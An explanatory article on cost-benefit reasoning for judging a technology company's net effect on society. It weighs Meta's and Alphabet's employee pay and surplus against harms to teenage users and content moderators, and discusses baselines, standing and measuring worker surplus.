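# Weighing a technology company's benefits to its employees against its harms to outsiders

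## The question, the groups affected and the basic terms

A company's net effect on society is the sum of everyone's gains and losses from the company's existence or conduct, compared with a stated alternative. Economists estimate what jobs, products and side effects are worth to the people they affect, while moral philosophers dispute whether one person's gain can make up for another person's loss. Large technology companies are hard to judge because they pay a fairly small workforce very well and affect billions of people who will never work for them.

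Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is an example. In its proxy statement for the annual shareholder vote, Meta (2026) reported that the median pay of its employees in 2025 was $388,200. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. The states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and hiding this from the public. Meta has not admitted wrongdoing, according to News From The States.

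Median pay at Google's parent company was $310,826 in 2025, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Good pay does not prove that staff are satisfied. Better evidence is that Google came 11th in a 2026 ranking of American employers by the job site Glassdoor, which is based on anonymous staff reviews. Only Google and the consultancy Bain have made that list in all 18 years of its existence, according to CBS News' *These are the best places to work in 2026, according to Glassdoor*. Google also faces similar accusations. A young woman in Los Angeles told a court that she had been hooked on Google's and Meta's platforms since childhood, and the jury held both companies responsible for the damage to her mental health. A judge has refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. The picture for Meta's own staff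 is more mixed. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* describes a suit by employees who say the company used AI to choose people for layoffs and disproportionately chose those on medical, parental or family leave.

### Three questions that people confuse

Whether the company is a good employer depends on how its jobs compare with the other jobs its employees could hold. Pay data and staff reviews are the right sort of evidence for this, and what happens to teenagers on Instagram is barely relevant.

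Whether society is better off for the company's existence depends on everyone's gains and losses, and on what would have existed instead. An excellent employer can leave society no better off, while a laboratory that underpaid its chemists would greatly benefit society if it produced a vaccine that saved a million lives.

Whether the company acts permissibly depends on its duties, such as to be honest, obtain consent and obey the law. Benefits that outweigh the harms do not by themselves make an act permissible. Some of the states' claims against Meta concern these duties. The states alleged that Meta misled the public and routinely collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. A parent could object to both even if the child had come to no harm.

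Much public argument goes wrong by using evidence for one of these questions to settle another. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified at the states' trial that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety. If he is right, that is a serious charge against Meta's conduct, but it is not evidence of how many teenagers were harmed, how badly, or what other users gained. Similarly, citing a median salary of $388,200 does not answer a complaint about what the product does to children.

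### The groups

Five groups cover nearly everyone whom a technology company affects.

- Employees have a contract with the company itself. Meta had 78,865 of them, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Much Meta Pays Employees*, and Alphabet about 190,820.
- Contractors do the company's work through another firm, or on their own account.
- Owners hold its shares. They range from a controlling founder to a saver whose pension fund has a sliver of the stock.
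- Users use the products, and they include the businesses that buy advertising. On an average day in December 2025, 3.58 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps.
- Non-users are all the others whom the company affects, such as the classmates of an Instagram user, the neighbours of a data centre or the staff of a newspaper that has lost its advertisers.

An outsider is anyone who neither works for the company nor owns it, so outsiders include both users and non-users. One person can belong to several groups. For example, Meta pays its staff partly in stock, so many employees are also owners. Employees below the top executives received about 61.6 million shares in 2025. Recording a share as both pay and a return to owners would count the same gain twice.

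Contractors are hard to classify as either employees or outsiders. Content moderators are the clearest example. They look at posts that users or software have flagged and decide whether to remove them. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* describes moderators reviewing material that includes violence and sexual abuse, taking roughly 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes making thousands of decisions in a shift. The outsourcing firm Sama hired people in Nairobi to do this work for Facebook. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reports that a group of them say the job left them with lasting psychological harm. Stockwell, in *Facebook inflicted ‘lifelong trauma’ on Kenyan content moderators*, adds that the head of mental health services at a Nairobi hospital diagnosed more than 140 moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder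 and other conditions. A law firm filed those diagnoses as part of a lawsuit against Meta and Sama, so they are evidence of serious illness among the moderators but not a reliable measure of how common it is.

These workers are insiders in some ways, since the platform depends on their work, they live on the wages, and any harm they suffer comes through the job. In other ways they are plainly outsiders. The review *When Testing AI Tests Us* recounts an interview with a moderator who lacked adequate health insurance and had to ask full-time employees at her company for money to see a psychiatrist. The contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended its contract. At a hearing over the layoffs, Meta's lawyer called the relationship with the local firm "purely commercial", while the union that brought the case argued that the companies formed a single corporate network,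 according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

Kenyan courts are considering the same problem. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, summarises a suit in which the former moderator Daniel Motaung accuses Sama and Meta of human trafficking, irregular pay and inadequate mental health support. A court ruled in February 2023 that Meta could be sued in Kenya, and an appeal court dismissed Meta's challenge in September 2024. BHRRC, an organisation that tracks human rights claims against companies, records that in February 2026 the employment court postponed a further ruling. The courts have so far decided that they can hear the case, but not what, if anything, each company owes the moderators.

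Whether contractors are labeled employees or outsiders affects a company's reported median pay. Meta excluded contractors and workers from third-party firms when it calculated its median. A company that counts this way raises its median pay when it moves its lowest-paid jobs to an outside firm, even if nobody gets a raise. The label cannot change the net effect, which includes everybody. The sensible course is to list contractors separately.

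### Basic terms

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. A teenager who sleeps badly for a year has lower welfare that year, even if she loses no money.

Surplus is what someone gets from an exchange beyond what they give up for it. A person who would pay $10 a month for a messaging app and gets it free has a surplus of $10 a month. A worker who takes a job gives up their next-best option, and employee surplus (economists also call it a rent) is what the job is worth to them beyond that. Suppose an engineer earns the median pay at Meta and could have earned the median pay at Alphabet, in a job she liked equally well apart from the pay. Her surplus is then $77,374 a year, about a fifth of her pay.

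An externality is an effect on people that the price of a transaction does not reflect. If advertisers pay a platform to hold pupils' attention until two in the morning, the effect on the teacher who faces a sleepy class is an externality. A free platform mainly makes its money by selling advertising, and the price of that advertising may not reflect effects on the users themselves either. Externalities can also be good, as when someone sees a flood warning on Facebook and tells a neighbouring household that has no account.

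A transfer is a gain to one person that comes from an equal loss to another, so the total does not change. If a platform raises a shop's fee by $100 and the shop keeps paying, the platform's owners gain the $100 that the shopkeeper loses.

The money in the Meta settlement is also mostly a transfer, from the company's owners to the states. Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) puts the guaranteed part at $12.1 billion over ten years, with another $5 billion if other major social media companies adopt comparable protections. Each year, the guaranteed part comes to about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. None of these amounts measures the harm. Before it settled, Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely if not impossible, and the final amount is what both sides would accept to end the trial. Unlike the money,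 the new limits on children's daily use change what happens to people and so can change the total.

A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If two engineers each prefer the other's shift, swapping shifts is a Pareto improvement. Few actions by a company with billions of users meet this standard, because they almost always make somebody worse off.

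Economists therefore often use a weaker standard, proposed by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain. The test doesn't require the winners to pay this compensation, which critics object to. If a company's 1,000 employees gain $100,000 each while 10 million users lose $5 each, the company passes, because the employees could pay the users $50 million and keep the other $50 million. If the users lose $11 each, it fails, because their total loss of $110 million exceeds the employees' gain of $100 million.

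With Meta's real numbers, a smaller harm to each user is enough to outweigh the benefit to employees. The company has about 45,000 daily users for every employee. If each employee gained $100,000 a year from working there, a figure used only for illustration, a loss of about $2.20 a year to each user would cancel the employees' entire gain, and a gain of the same size to each user would match it. Employees are likely to account for a small part of the total effect, whether that total is positive or negative.

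### What "diffuse" and "concentrated" mean

Critics of large platforms often say that the benefits are concentrated and the harms diffuse. "Diffuse" can mean that a harm reaches many people, that it is small for each of them, or that it is hard to trace to its cause. Some harms are diffuse in all three senses, but many are not.

| Harm | Reaches many people? | Small for each? | Hard to trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
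| A messaging app fails for an hour | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heavy users sleep a few minutes less each night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A platform helps bring on depression in a small share of teenagers | Depends on the platform's size | No | Yes |
| Moderators develop trauma from violent videos | No | No | Less so, since watching them is the job |

The row on depression is the difficult one, because people can be badly hurt even when the victims are hard to identify. In the Los Angeles case, the harm to one person was serious enough for a jury to award millions, but it took a trial to connect that harm to the platforms. Meta still disputes the jury's findings and has appealed, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

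Suppose a product causes a serious illness in one user out of every 100,000. Among 3.58 billion users, about 35,800 would get sick, and few of them could ever show what made them sick. If each illness does $100,000 worth of damage, the average loss is only $1 per user, which is not what any actual person loses. The number of victims and the size of each loss matter for how one adds up the losses. The difficulty of tracing a loss to the product limits how confident anyone can be that the company caused it.

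Calling a benefit "concentrated" can likewise mean that it goes to few people, is large for each of them, or is easy to trace. A tech salary usually seems to be all three, though an engineer with an equally good offer elsewhere gains very little by taking the job. Free video calls may matter enormously to a grandmother whose family has emigrated, but a great many people are in her position, and their gains appear in no company's accounts. Meta's profit of about $60 billion in 2025 benefits Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and controlling shareholder, more than almost anyone else, while a pension saver gains perhaps a few dollars.

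### The steps of the judgement

1. Choose the baseline, meaning the alternative state of the world with which to compare the actual one.
2. Decide who has standing, meaning whose gains and losses count.
3. Measure what employees gain, and enter contractors and owners separately.
4. Measure what users and non-users gain and lose.
5. Put the gains and losses on one scale and cancel out the transfers.
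6. Decide whether many small losses may be added up against large gains to a few.
7. Ask separately whether the company acts permissibly.
8. Decide whether the evidence supports one verdict on the whole company or only verdicts on parts of what it does.

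## Choosing the comparison and deciding whose interests count

A claim about a company's net effect, such as "Facebook does more good than harm", has no clear meaning until someone names the baseline, meaning the situation they are comparing it with.

Regulators routinely compare a proposed rule with a baseline, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) defines as the best assessment of the world without the rule. *Cost–Benefit Analysis*, a standard textbook by Boardman, Greenberg, Vining and colleagues, also treats the status quo as the usual benchmark. That works for a rule that does not exist yet, but a company that has been running for twenty years is already part of the status quo. Anyone judging it has to imagine the world without it and decide what would have taken its place.

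### Four possible baselines

Suppose a company called Lark runs a messaging app and a video feed. The feed causes many teenagers to lose sleep and makes some of them ill, partly because Lark sends them notifications at night. The table gives made-up figures, in millions of dollars a year, for what each group gains or loses compared with a world without such products. It does the same for a rival that never sends notifications at night, and for Lark if it stopped sending them at night.

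| | Lark as it is | A rival in Lark's place | Lark without night notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Owners | 150 | 140 | 95 |
| Users of the messaging app | 600 | 550 | 600 |
| Users' enjoyment of the video feed | 300 | 250 | 240 |
| Harm to teenagers | −700 | −400 | −350 |
| Total | 400 | 580 | 630 |

The simplest baseline is a world in which Lark never existed and nothing took its place. Against that baseline, Lark's net effect is +$400 million a year. Impact Frontiers' *Module Overview*, a guide for investors, similarly defines a company's impact as the outcome people experience minus the outcome they would probably have experienced without it. The definition doesn't specify what would have happened without the company, and it is seldom believable that nothing would have taken its place. MySpace and Friendster were running before Facebook launched, so without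 Facebook, people would probably have used another social network.

If the rival had taken Lark's place, the total would have been $580 million, so Lark's net effect is −$180 million. Lark has slightly better products than the rival, and its staff and owners do slightly better too. Society is still worse off with Lark, because the rival would have harmed teenagers less.

This result depends heavily on the rival. A more aggressive rival that did $1 billion of harm would have brought the total to −$20 million. Lark's net effect would then be +$420 million, which is better than its result against nothing. When nobody knows which rival would have won, an honest analyst reports both results. Competition authorities sometimes have to do this with mergers. BIICL's *The use of the counterfactual in antitrust* explains that the status quo may be the wrong comparison if competition would have deteriorated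 even without the merger. The authority then has to assess two alternative worlds.

Closing Lark today is different from Lark never having existed, because users have years of photos and contacts on the app and employees have bought houses near the office. Suppose the rival would take over all of Lark's users, but the move would cost $250 million in lost files, broken contacts and months of job-hunting. The alternative is then worth $330 million in the first year, and Lark's net effect that year is +$70 million. In every later year it is −$180 million. The total is therefore −$110 million after two years, so someone who looks only one year ahead would keep Lark open, while someone who looks further would close it.

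The same distinction came up in a dispute over renewing the licences of river projects. Conservation groups wanted to compare the projects with the river basin as it would have been without them. The court instead used the river as it stood, according to Aviation & Airport Development Law's *The California Supreme Court Clarifies Environmental Review Baselines* (2010). This makes sense for a licensing authority, which cannot undo the past fifty years, but less sense for a historian asking whether the dams had been a good idea.

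Lark could also carry on without the night notifications. The total would then be $630 million, which is $230 million more than with them. That difference is the net effect of the notifications, not of the company. This comparison is the most useful one for most legal and political disputes, since few people who object to Instagram's effect on teenagers want to abolish Meta.

Courts do not always make this comparison. In a brief in the US government's monopoly case against Google, the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, criticised the trial court for treating the comparison as unnecessary. The brief is right that "Compared to what?" is a basic question in economics, but the evidence to answer it may not exist. BIICL gives the example of a dominant company that begins to abuse its position just as a new competitor arrives. Past data cannot show what the market would have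 looked like without the abuse, because the competitor was never present before it began.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A regulator considering a ban needs to know what would happen if the company closed, while a court considering an order against one practice needs to know what would happen without that practice. To judge whether society is better off because the company exists, the best comparison is usually with the rival that would have taken its place, because this separates what the company added from what people would have had anyway. For a platform as large as Facebook, however, it may not be possible to describe that alternative world.

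### The unit and the period

Lark's total also hides a large difference between its two products. Suppose the messaging app accounts for $30 million of the employees' gain and $110 million of the owners', and the video feed accounts for the rest. Compared with a world without either product, the app is worth $740 million a year and the feed −$340 million. Although the feed does more harm than good, a spokesman could truthfully say that Lark as a whole does far more good than harm, because the company's total is +$400 million.

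The same problem arises with real companies. The Los Angeles verdict against Google concerned YouTube. If Google can change how YouTube treats children and still keep Google Maps, the many hours Maps may save drivers are not a reason to leave YouTube as it is.

Combining products is legitimate when one could not exist without the other. If the feed's advertising paid for the messaging app, closing the feed might force the app to close too, so the two would have to be judged together. In this example the app makes most of the profit, so Lark cannot justify combining them on these grounds.

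Porat and Posner (2014), in *Offsetting Benefits*, apply similar reasoning to the law. They argue that if a single act causes a harm of 100 and a benefit of 80, its social cost is 20, and the wrongdoer should generally pay 20. Their example depends on the harm and the benefit coming from the same act. Sending a notification at two in the morning does not produce the benefits of the messaging app, so Lark cannot use those benefits to offset the harm.

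The baseline for judging a single decision has to include a guess about how the company would react to the alternative. Without the notifications, the feed's $40 million profit would become a $15 million loss. If Lark responded by closing the feed, the alternative would be worth $740 million instead of $630 million, and the notifications would look even worse.

The choice of period also matters. A ride-hailing company may spend its first five years selling trips below cost, with investors covering the losses, and the next five raising fares. Passengers' gains in the first period are a poor guide to their gains in the second. A fair assessment of the whole company would cover both periods, but a city deciding whether to renew its permit should consider mainly the years ahead.

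Boardman and colleagues distinguish analyses made before, during and after a project. An analysis made during a project should leave out sunk costs, which nobody can recover. People find this hard. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government power company, went on to finish the Tellico Dam after it was 90% complete, even though the remaining costs exceeded the remaining benefits.

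A company can therefore be worth keeping even if it was never worth founding. If Lark has spent $5 billion on data centres, closing it will not recover the money. Ten years of damage to teenagers belongs in a judgement of Lark's history, but closing Lark today would prevent only future damage. Counting the past harm as a reason to close Lark is the same mistake as keeping it open because it was expensive to build.

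### Signs of a badly chosen baseline

The most common trick is to use different baselines for the benefits and the harms. Suppose Lark's defenders credit it with the whole $1,100 million that employees, owners and users gain, as if nobody else would have supplied anything. They then count only $300 million of the harm, because a rival would have caused the other $400 million anyway. This gives Lark a net benefit of $800 million, twice the result of comparing it with nothing and far above the result of comparing it with the rival.

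Critics can do the reverse. They credit Lark with only $120 million of the benefits, because a rival would have supplied the other $980 million, but blame it for all $700 million of the harm, which gives a net of −$580 million. Neither figure compares Lark with a possible world, because each assumes the rival exists when counting either the benefits or the harms, but not both.

A comparison is also suspect if it assumes that the alternative world would never have changed. An analyst who compares a social network with the newspapers of 2004 should ask what would have happened to newspapers by now if the network had never launched. Some of their advertising would probably have moved online anyway. Comparing the network with an imaginary rival that has every benefit and no harms is just as suspect, unless someone can explain how that rival would have made money and why it would have beaten less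 scrupulous competitors.

Some analyses have no baseline to criticise. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, scored 72 US regulatory analyses from 2008 to 2010 on how well they described the world without the rule. The average was 2.4 out of 5. Fifteen scored one, the mark for a baseline that an agency asserted without evidence, and four scored zero. These government agencies had instructions to set a baseline, so there is little reason to expect better from a company's press release or a campaign against the company.

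### Foreigners, children and future people

Even with a clear baseline, an analyst has to decide whose gains and losses to count. In *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, Whittington and MacRae (1986) called this the problem of standing, by analogy with the right to bring a case in court. They complained that analysts paid too little attention to it, and named foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals as hard cases.

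They described four ways a person can have standing. The person may take part in the decision, or analysts may count the person's preferences. If the person cannot express preferences, analysts may count their welfare instead. Someone the person did not choose may also speak for them. A Meta shareholder with a vote, an adult user, a baby and a person born in 2090 would all have standing, but in different ways.

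Whittington and MacRae wanted analysts to be open about these problems, which they thought could not always be solved. In *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) found that most government agencies still gave only vague or permissive guidance.

The early debate was partly about national borders. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, tried to settle the hard cases by returning to the values behind cost-benefit analysis, and proposed ignoring borders. Whittington and MacRae replied that the costs and benefits would then have no limit. Zerbe (1991), in *Comment*, argued that standing is simply a question of rights. Dobes, in *Defining Regional “Standing” for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries*, explains that Zerbe's test is whether a person can sue in the country's courts. Under this test, if Canadians who breathe fumes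 from an American factory cannot sue in the United States, an American analysis leaves out the harm to them.

Zerbe's test is clear, but it gives strange results for a global company. Kenya's courts have ruled that they can hear the Nairobi moderators' claims against Meta. Under Zerbe's test, the moderators' suffering counts in a Kenyan analysis only because of that ruling, even though the ruling did not change how much they had suffered. Dobes makes the related objection that access to the courts is too narrow a guide to whose costs and benefits count, which is what standing is meant to establish.

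National tallies can also be lopsided. An American tally of Meta would include the profits that American shareholders make from users abroad but exclude any harm to those users. Dobes found a similar inconsistency in Australia, where states generally count only their own residents but use a carbon price that probably reflects damage around the world.

Trumbull's approach is better for a company with billions of users. Whittington and MacRae were right that the sum needs a limit, but the limit can be based on the size of an effect rather than a person's nationality. An analyst can ignore effects too small to change the answer, wherever they occur, and then give a separate subtotal for each country whose government has a decision to make.

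Children's interests clearly count, but analysts cannot always measure them in the usual way. University of Queensland's *Standing and Perspective in CBA*, a textbook chapter, points out that infants have no developed preferences and no money of their own. It is therefore pointless to ask what they would pay to avoid a harm, and analysts have to look at their welfare directly.

Teenagers are a harder case because they do have preferences. A fifteen-year-old may beg to keep using an app that stops her from sleeping. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind to choose. He thought only true preferences should count. This helps with the teenager, but someone still has to judge what she would want if she were thinking clearly,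 and the company and her parents may well disagree.

Future people can also gain or lose, for example from research a company publishes or carbon its data centres emit. Giving them standing may make little difference in practice, because analysts usually discount later effects, which means giving them less weight than present ones. *A Foundation for Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Zerbe, 2023) discusses the 3% and 7% annual rates that US guidance has used. At 3%, $100 million of damage fifty years from now counts as about $23 million, and at 7% as about $3.4 million. An analysis that includes future people should therefore state its discount rate and show the result at another rate.

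### Whether gains from wrongdoing count

Suppose now that Lark's night notifications are unlawful. They bring in $75 million a year. Of this, $20 million pays the wages of 100 engineers, who could earn a total of $15 million in their next-best jobs, and the owners keep the other $55 million. The engineers therefore gain $5 million, or $50,000 each. Should their gain and the owners' gain count?

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether to count an offender's gains from crime. Miceli (2021), in *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?*, traces the dispute to Gary Becker, who treated crime as an externality and calculated its net harm by subtracting the offender's gain from the victim's loss. George Stigler objected that there was no evidence that society values what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime.

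The choice of whose interests count can change the total a great deal. If a thief steals $100, the theft is a transfer that leaves the total unchanged when the thief's gain counts, and a loss of $100 when it doesn't.

Whittington and MacRae listed criminals among the hard cases, and their call for openness suggests reporting the result both ways. Lark's notifications make society $230 million worse off if every gain is counted, and $290 million worse off if the $60 million that employees and owners gain unlawfully is left out. The notifications are harmful either way, so the dispute makes no practical difference here. It would matter if they did only $100 million of harm, because their net effect would then be +$20 million with the unlawful gains and −$40 million without them.

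Trumbull and his co-author Lewin argued that when society calls conduct criminal, it implies that the conduct has no social value. On a strict reading, this excludes the whole $60 million from the comparison, including the engineers' share. But the argument relies on the special stigma of crime, and much corporate wrongdoing is not criminal. The states' case against Meta, for example, was a civil suit.

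Zerbe reaches a similar result by arguing from rights. A thief has no right to stolen goods, so their value to the thief counts as zero. The same reasoning excludes the owners' $55 million, but its effect on the wages is less clear. An engineer who took the job in good faith has a legal right to her pay, so her $50,000 seems to count under Zerbe's principle, though the gain of a manager who knew the practice was unlawful may not.

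Zerbe makes an exception when the law is in question. A legislature deciding whether to ban night notifications would have to count the full $60 million, since otherwise it would be assuming the answer. The exception is sensible, but it reveals a weakness in the rule. If one state allows the notifications and its neighbour bans them, an engineer's wage counts in the first state and perhaps not in the second, even though she does the same work and pays the same rent.

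Harsanyi excluded preferences motivated by sadism, envy, resentment or malice, whether or not anyone had broken the law. He reasoned that morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. The engineers' interest in their wages easily passes this test, because they want to pay their mortgages and most would be just as happy if the money came from something harmless. The owners' interest in profits passes for the same reason.

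According to Miceli, Steven Shavell drew a similar line. He thought society was more likely to value a benefit such as reaching a destination on time than enjoyment of the victim's suffering. Harsanyi was also attracted to a broader rule, from the philosopher Leonard Nelson, that would disregard all illegitimate interests. That rule might exclude Lark's profits, but Nelson never clearly explained how to tell which interests are legitimate.

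The best approach is to count the gains to the engineers and the owners, listing each separately so that anyone who disagrees can remove them. The main reason, given by David Friedman, whom Miceli also discusses, is that analysts who first sort people into the deserving and the undeserving will only get back the moral conclusion they started with. A net effect is supposed to describe what happened to everyone, and the engineers are $5 million better off. Whether Lark was entitled to make the money that way is a separate question about its duties, and counting the wages does not give anyone a right to keep earning them.

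## Measuring what employees gain

Payroll, a common measure of what a company does for its employees, greatly exaggerates the benefit. If each of Meta's 78,865 employees earned the company's median pay, its payroll would be about $30.6 billion a year. But nearly all of them could work somewhere else, many for good pay. An engineer who leaves a hospital's software team for Meta gains only the difference between the two jobs.

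Her labour is also a cost to society, because the hospital loses the software she would have written. When almost everyone who wants a job has one, her pay is a reasonable measure of that cost, since other employers would have paid about as much for her time. A politician who praises a company for creating ten thousand such jobs is counting a cost as a benefit. The praise makes more sense when the company hires people who would otherwise be out of work, because the free time and unpaid work at home they give up are usually worth much less than a salary.

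### From pay to surplus

Employee surplus compares whole jobs:

Surplus = (pay + value of non-wage goods) − (the same sum for the next-best option)

Non-wage goods include a short commute, flexible hours, pleasant colleagues and interesting work. Each is worth whatever pay the worker would give up to have it. Subtracting her reservation wage, the lowest pay at which she would stay, from her actual pay gives the same figure.

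The engineer in the earlier example earned $77,374 more at Meta than she could at Alphabet, and liked the two jobs equally well. Suppose instead that she would give up $50,000 a year to have the more pleasant job at Alphabet. Her surplus at Meta falls to $27,374. If she would give up $90,000, she would be better off at Alphabet. Part of a high salary may therefore compensate for an unpleasant job, and a salary table cannot show how large that part is.

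Taxes also take part of the surplus. At a 40% rate, the engineer who likes both jobs equally would keep about $46,400 of her extra pay and the government would get about $31,000. The government's share should be counted in the total, but not as a gain to employees.

Under this definition, a worker's surplus rises when her alternatives get worse. Suppose technology companies secretly agreed not to hire each other's staff, and the engineer's best outside offer fell to $250,000. Her surplus would rise from $77,374 to $138,200, although she would be no better off. Taking the next-best option from the baseline solves this problem. To measure what the agreement did to her, we would use the offers she would have had without it.

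### What workers would give up to stay

Researchers can see what people earn, but not their next-best options. *Imperfect Competition, Compensating Differentials and Rent Sharing in the U.S. Labor Market* (Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler, 2019) estimates indirectly how much workers gain over those options. It uses linked tax records of US businesses and workers from 2001 to 2015, covering 89.6 million workers and 6.5 million firms.

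Their method relies on what happens when a firm becomes permanently more productive. The firm wants more staff, so it has to offer higher pay. It cannot tell which of its workers would have stayed for less, so it raises pay for everyone with the same skills. If a small raise attracts many applicants, workers must see employers as nearly interchangeable, and few would lose much by moving. If the firm needs a large raise to attract anyone, people must have strong reasons to prefer their current jobs.

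When a firm's value added (its receipts minus the cost of the goods it sold) rose permanently by 10%, the pay of existing staff rose by about 1.3%. This implies that a firm offering 1% more pay would end up with about 6.5% more workers. In the researchers' model, the average worker's surplus, meaning the pay they would give up to avoid moving to their next-best firm, is 1 / (1 + 6.5) of their pay, or about 13% (about $5,400 a year). They would give up 18%, or about $7,300, to avoid moving to a different industry or area. Employers gained about as much from the employment relationship as workers did.

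The researchers checked the result by comparing construction firms that won a contract at auction for the first time with firms that bid and lost. This gave almost the same estimate of how much workers' pay rises when their firm does well. The main weakness is that the model leaves out unemployment and assumes people can change jobs without expense or difficulty. The 13% is therefore what someone would lose by moving immediately to their next-best job, and a person who is laid off may lose much more.

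At 13% of the median salary, a Meta employee's surplus would be about $50,500 a year, and the whole workforce's would be about $4 billion. A gain or loss of only $1.11 a year to each of Meta's daily users would equal the workforce's total.

Technology staff may differ from the average worker, though the evidence on how is mixed. Alonzo and Gallipoli, in *The Changing Value of Employment and Its Implications*, found that the surplus from employment has grown for educated workers since 1980 but stagnated for others. Lamadon and colleagues estimate that moving from the lowest-paying type of firm to the highest raises earnings far more for highly skilled workers than for less skilled ones.

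But highly skilled people earn a lot almost anywhere. Differences between workers explained about 72% of the variation in earnings, while differences between employers explained only about 4% on their own. An engineer earning $388,200 would probably earn most of that at her next job. Workers in service industries also moved more readily for higher pay than those in manufacturing and other goods industries, which implies that their surplus is smaller. A software engineer in San Francisco, with dozens of possible employers nearby, may lose very little by changing jobs.

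The national average is therefore only a starting point for a company like Meta. Even if the true figure were 30% of payroll, the employees' total surplus would be about $9.2 billion.

### Who gains when a company succeeds

Gains also differ widely between employees, which an average doesn't show. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2018) compared US firms whose first patent application was initially allowed with similar firms whose first application was initially rejected. The two groups had been doing about equally well beforehand, so later differences in pay were probably due to the patents.

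Among the fifth of patent applications that the researchers predicted would be most valuable, approval raised combined staff earnings and operating profit by about $12,400 per employee a year. Average earnings rose by $3,700, so workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar. Low-value patents had no detectable effect.

Most of the gains went to people who were already well placed. Workers who were at the firm when it applied for the patent, and who stayed, gained about $7,800 a year. New hires' starting pay did not detectably change. Inventors gained $17,000 and everyone else $2,000, according to NBER's *Employees See Wage Gains when Small Firms Win Patents* (2019). Men's earnings also rose more than women's. Kline and colleagues think firms share their gains with the people who would be hardest to replace. They estimate that replacing an experienced worker costs roughly as much as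 a new hire earns in a year.

The median firm in the study had only 17 employees, so Meta and Google may not share their gains in the same proportions. Still, the study shows why a company's success is weak evidence that its whole workforce benefits. A patent also lets its owner keep rivals out and charge more, so some of the $12,400 may have been a transfer from customers who paid higher prices.

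### What losing a job costs

The surplus is a yearly gain for people who have the job. Closing or shrinking a company also imposes a one-off cost on the people who have to find new work. Regulators have traditionally left this cost out of their calculations. Posner, in *Does Regulation Kill Jobs?*, suggests that this may be because a lost job is not a social cost in standard economic models. In those models, the worker finds another job, or investment moves elsewhere and creates one for somebody else.

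Posner and Masur (2011), in *Regulation, Unemployment, and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argued that agencies should predict how many people a rule would put out of work and count the cost, which might exceed $100,000 per worker. The cost arises mainly because workers' skills and knowledge are worth less to a new employer than to their old one. Kuminoff, Schoellman and Timmins later wrote that there was still no widely accepted way to put a money value on the jobs that regulations create or destroy.

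The cost of losing a job depends mostly on how long people are out of work and how much they earn afterwards. When jobs are plentiful, a worker who earns $40,000 a year and values her free time at half her wage might find an equally good job in five weeks. She would lose about $3,800 in pay but gain free time worth about $1,900, for a net loss of about $1,900.

In a deep recession, she might be out of work for thirty weeks and then earn 6% less for six years. She would lose about $23,100 while unemployed and $14,400 afterward. Subtracting $11,500 for the value of her free time leaves a loss of $26,000. Long unemployment can also make people ill and set back their children's schooling. If those effects and the job hunt cost another $11,000, the total is about $37,000, or nearly a year's pay.

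Posner and Masur's figure is much higher because it relies on studies of mass layoffs. The economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that long-serving workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' when it was above 8%. These workers had spent years learning how one employer worked, and they were looking for jobs at the same time as many of their former colleagues.

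The $100,000 figure is therefore reasonable when a large employer closes in a town with little other work, especially during a recession, but far too high for scattered job losses in a strong economy. An engineer laid off during a technology boom will usually be close to the five-week case, although the sums are larger because her pay is higher. Telus's layoff of 2,062 people in Barcelona after it lost Meta's contract is closer to the mass-layoff case, since they all needed new jobs in the same city at once.

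These costs count if the baseline is closing the company now, but not if the baseline is a world where the company never existed. An analyst should avoid adding them to the surplus for the same years, because the two overlap. If a worker earns 6% less after a layoff, part of that 6% is the surplus she used to receive.

### Accounts that start from salaries

Some accounting methods give far larger figures. Serafeim (2021) applied a method developed at Harvard to eight leading companies and valued their employment impact at 59% to 80% of the salaries they paid. The method is part of a project that also covers customers and the environment. Harvard Business School's *IWA Accounting for Employment Impact at Scale Data* explains how researchers take figures that companies already disclose, estimate the effects on people, and convert those effects into money using people's preferences or the cost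 of the damage.

One method counts a worker's pay as a benefit, then adjusts it for the quality of the jobs and for whom the company hires. The surplus method counts only the part of that pay the worker could not have earned elsewhere. The table shows the results of both methods for an employee earning Meta's median salary.

| Way of measuring the benefit | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|
| Salary | $388,200 |
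| Impact accounts, if Meta fell in the range of the eight companies | $229,000 to $311,000 |
| Extra pay compared with an equally pleasant job at Alphabet | $77,374 |
| Average US surplus of 13% | About $50,500 |

The range from the impact accounts would be right only if the employee's next-best option were worth very little. That may be true of someone with no other prospects, but it is implausible for most engineers. Anyone using these accounts to judge a company's net effect would overstate the employees' gains several times over.

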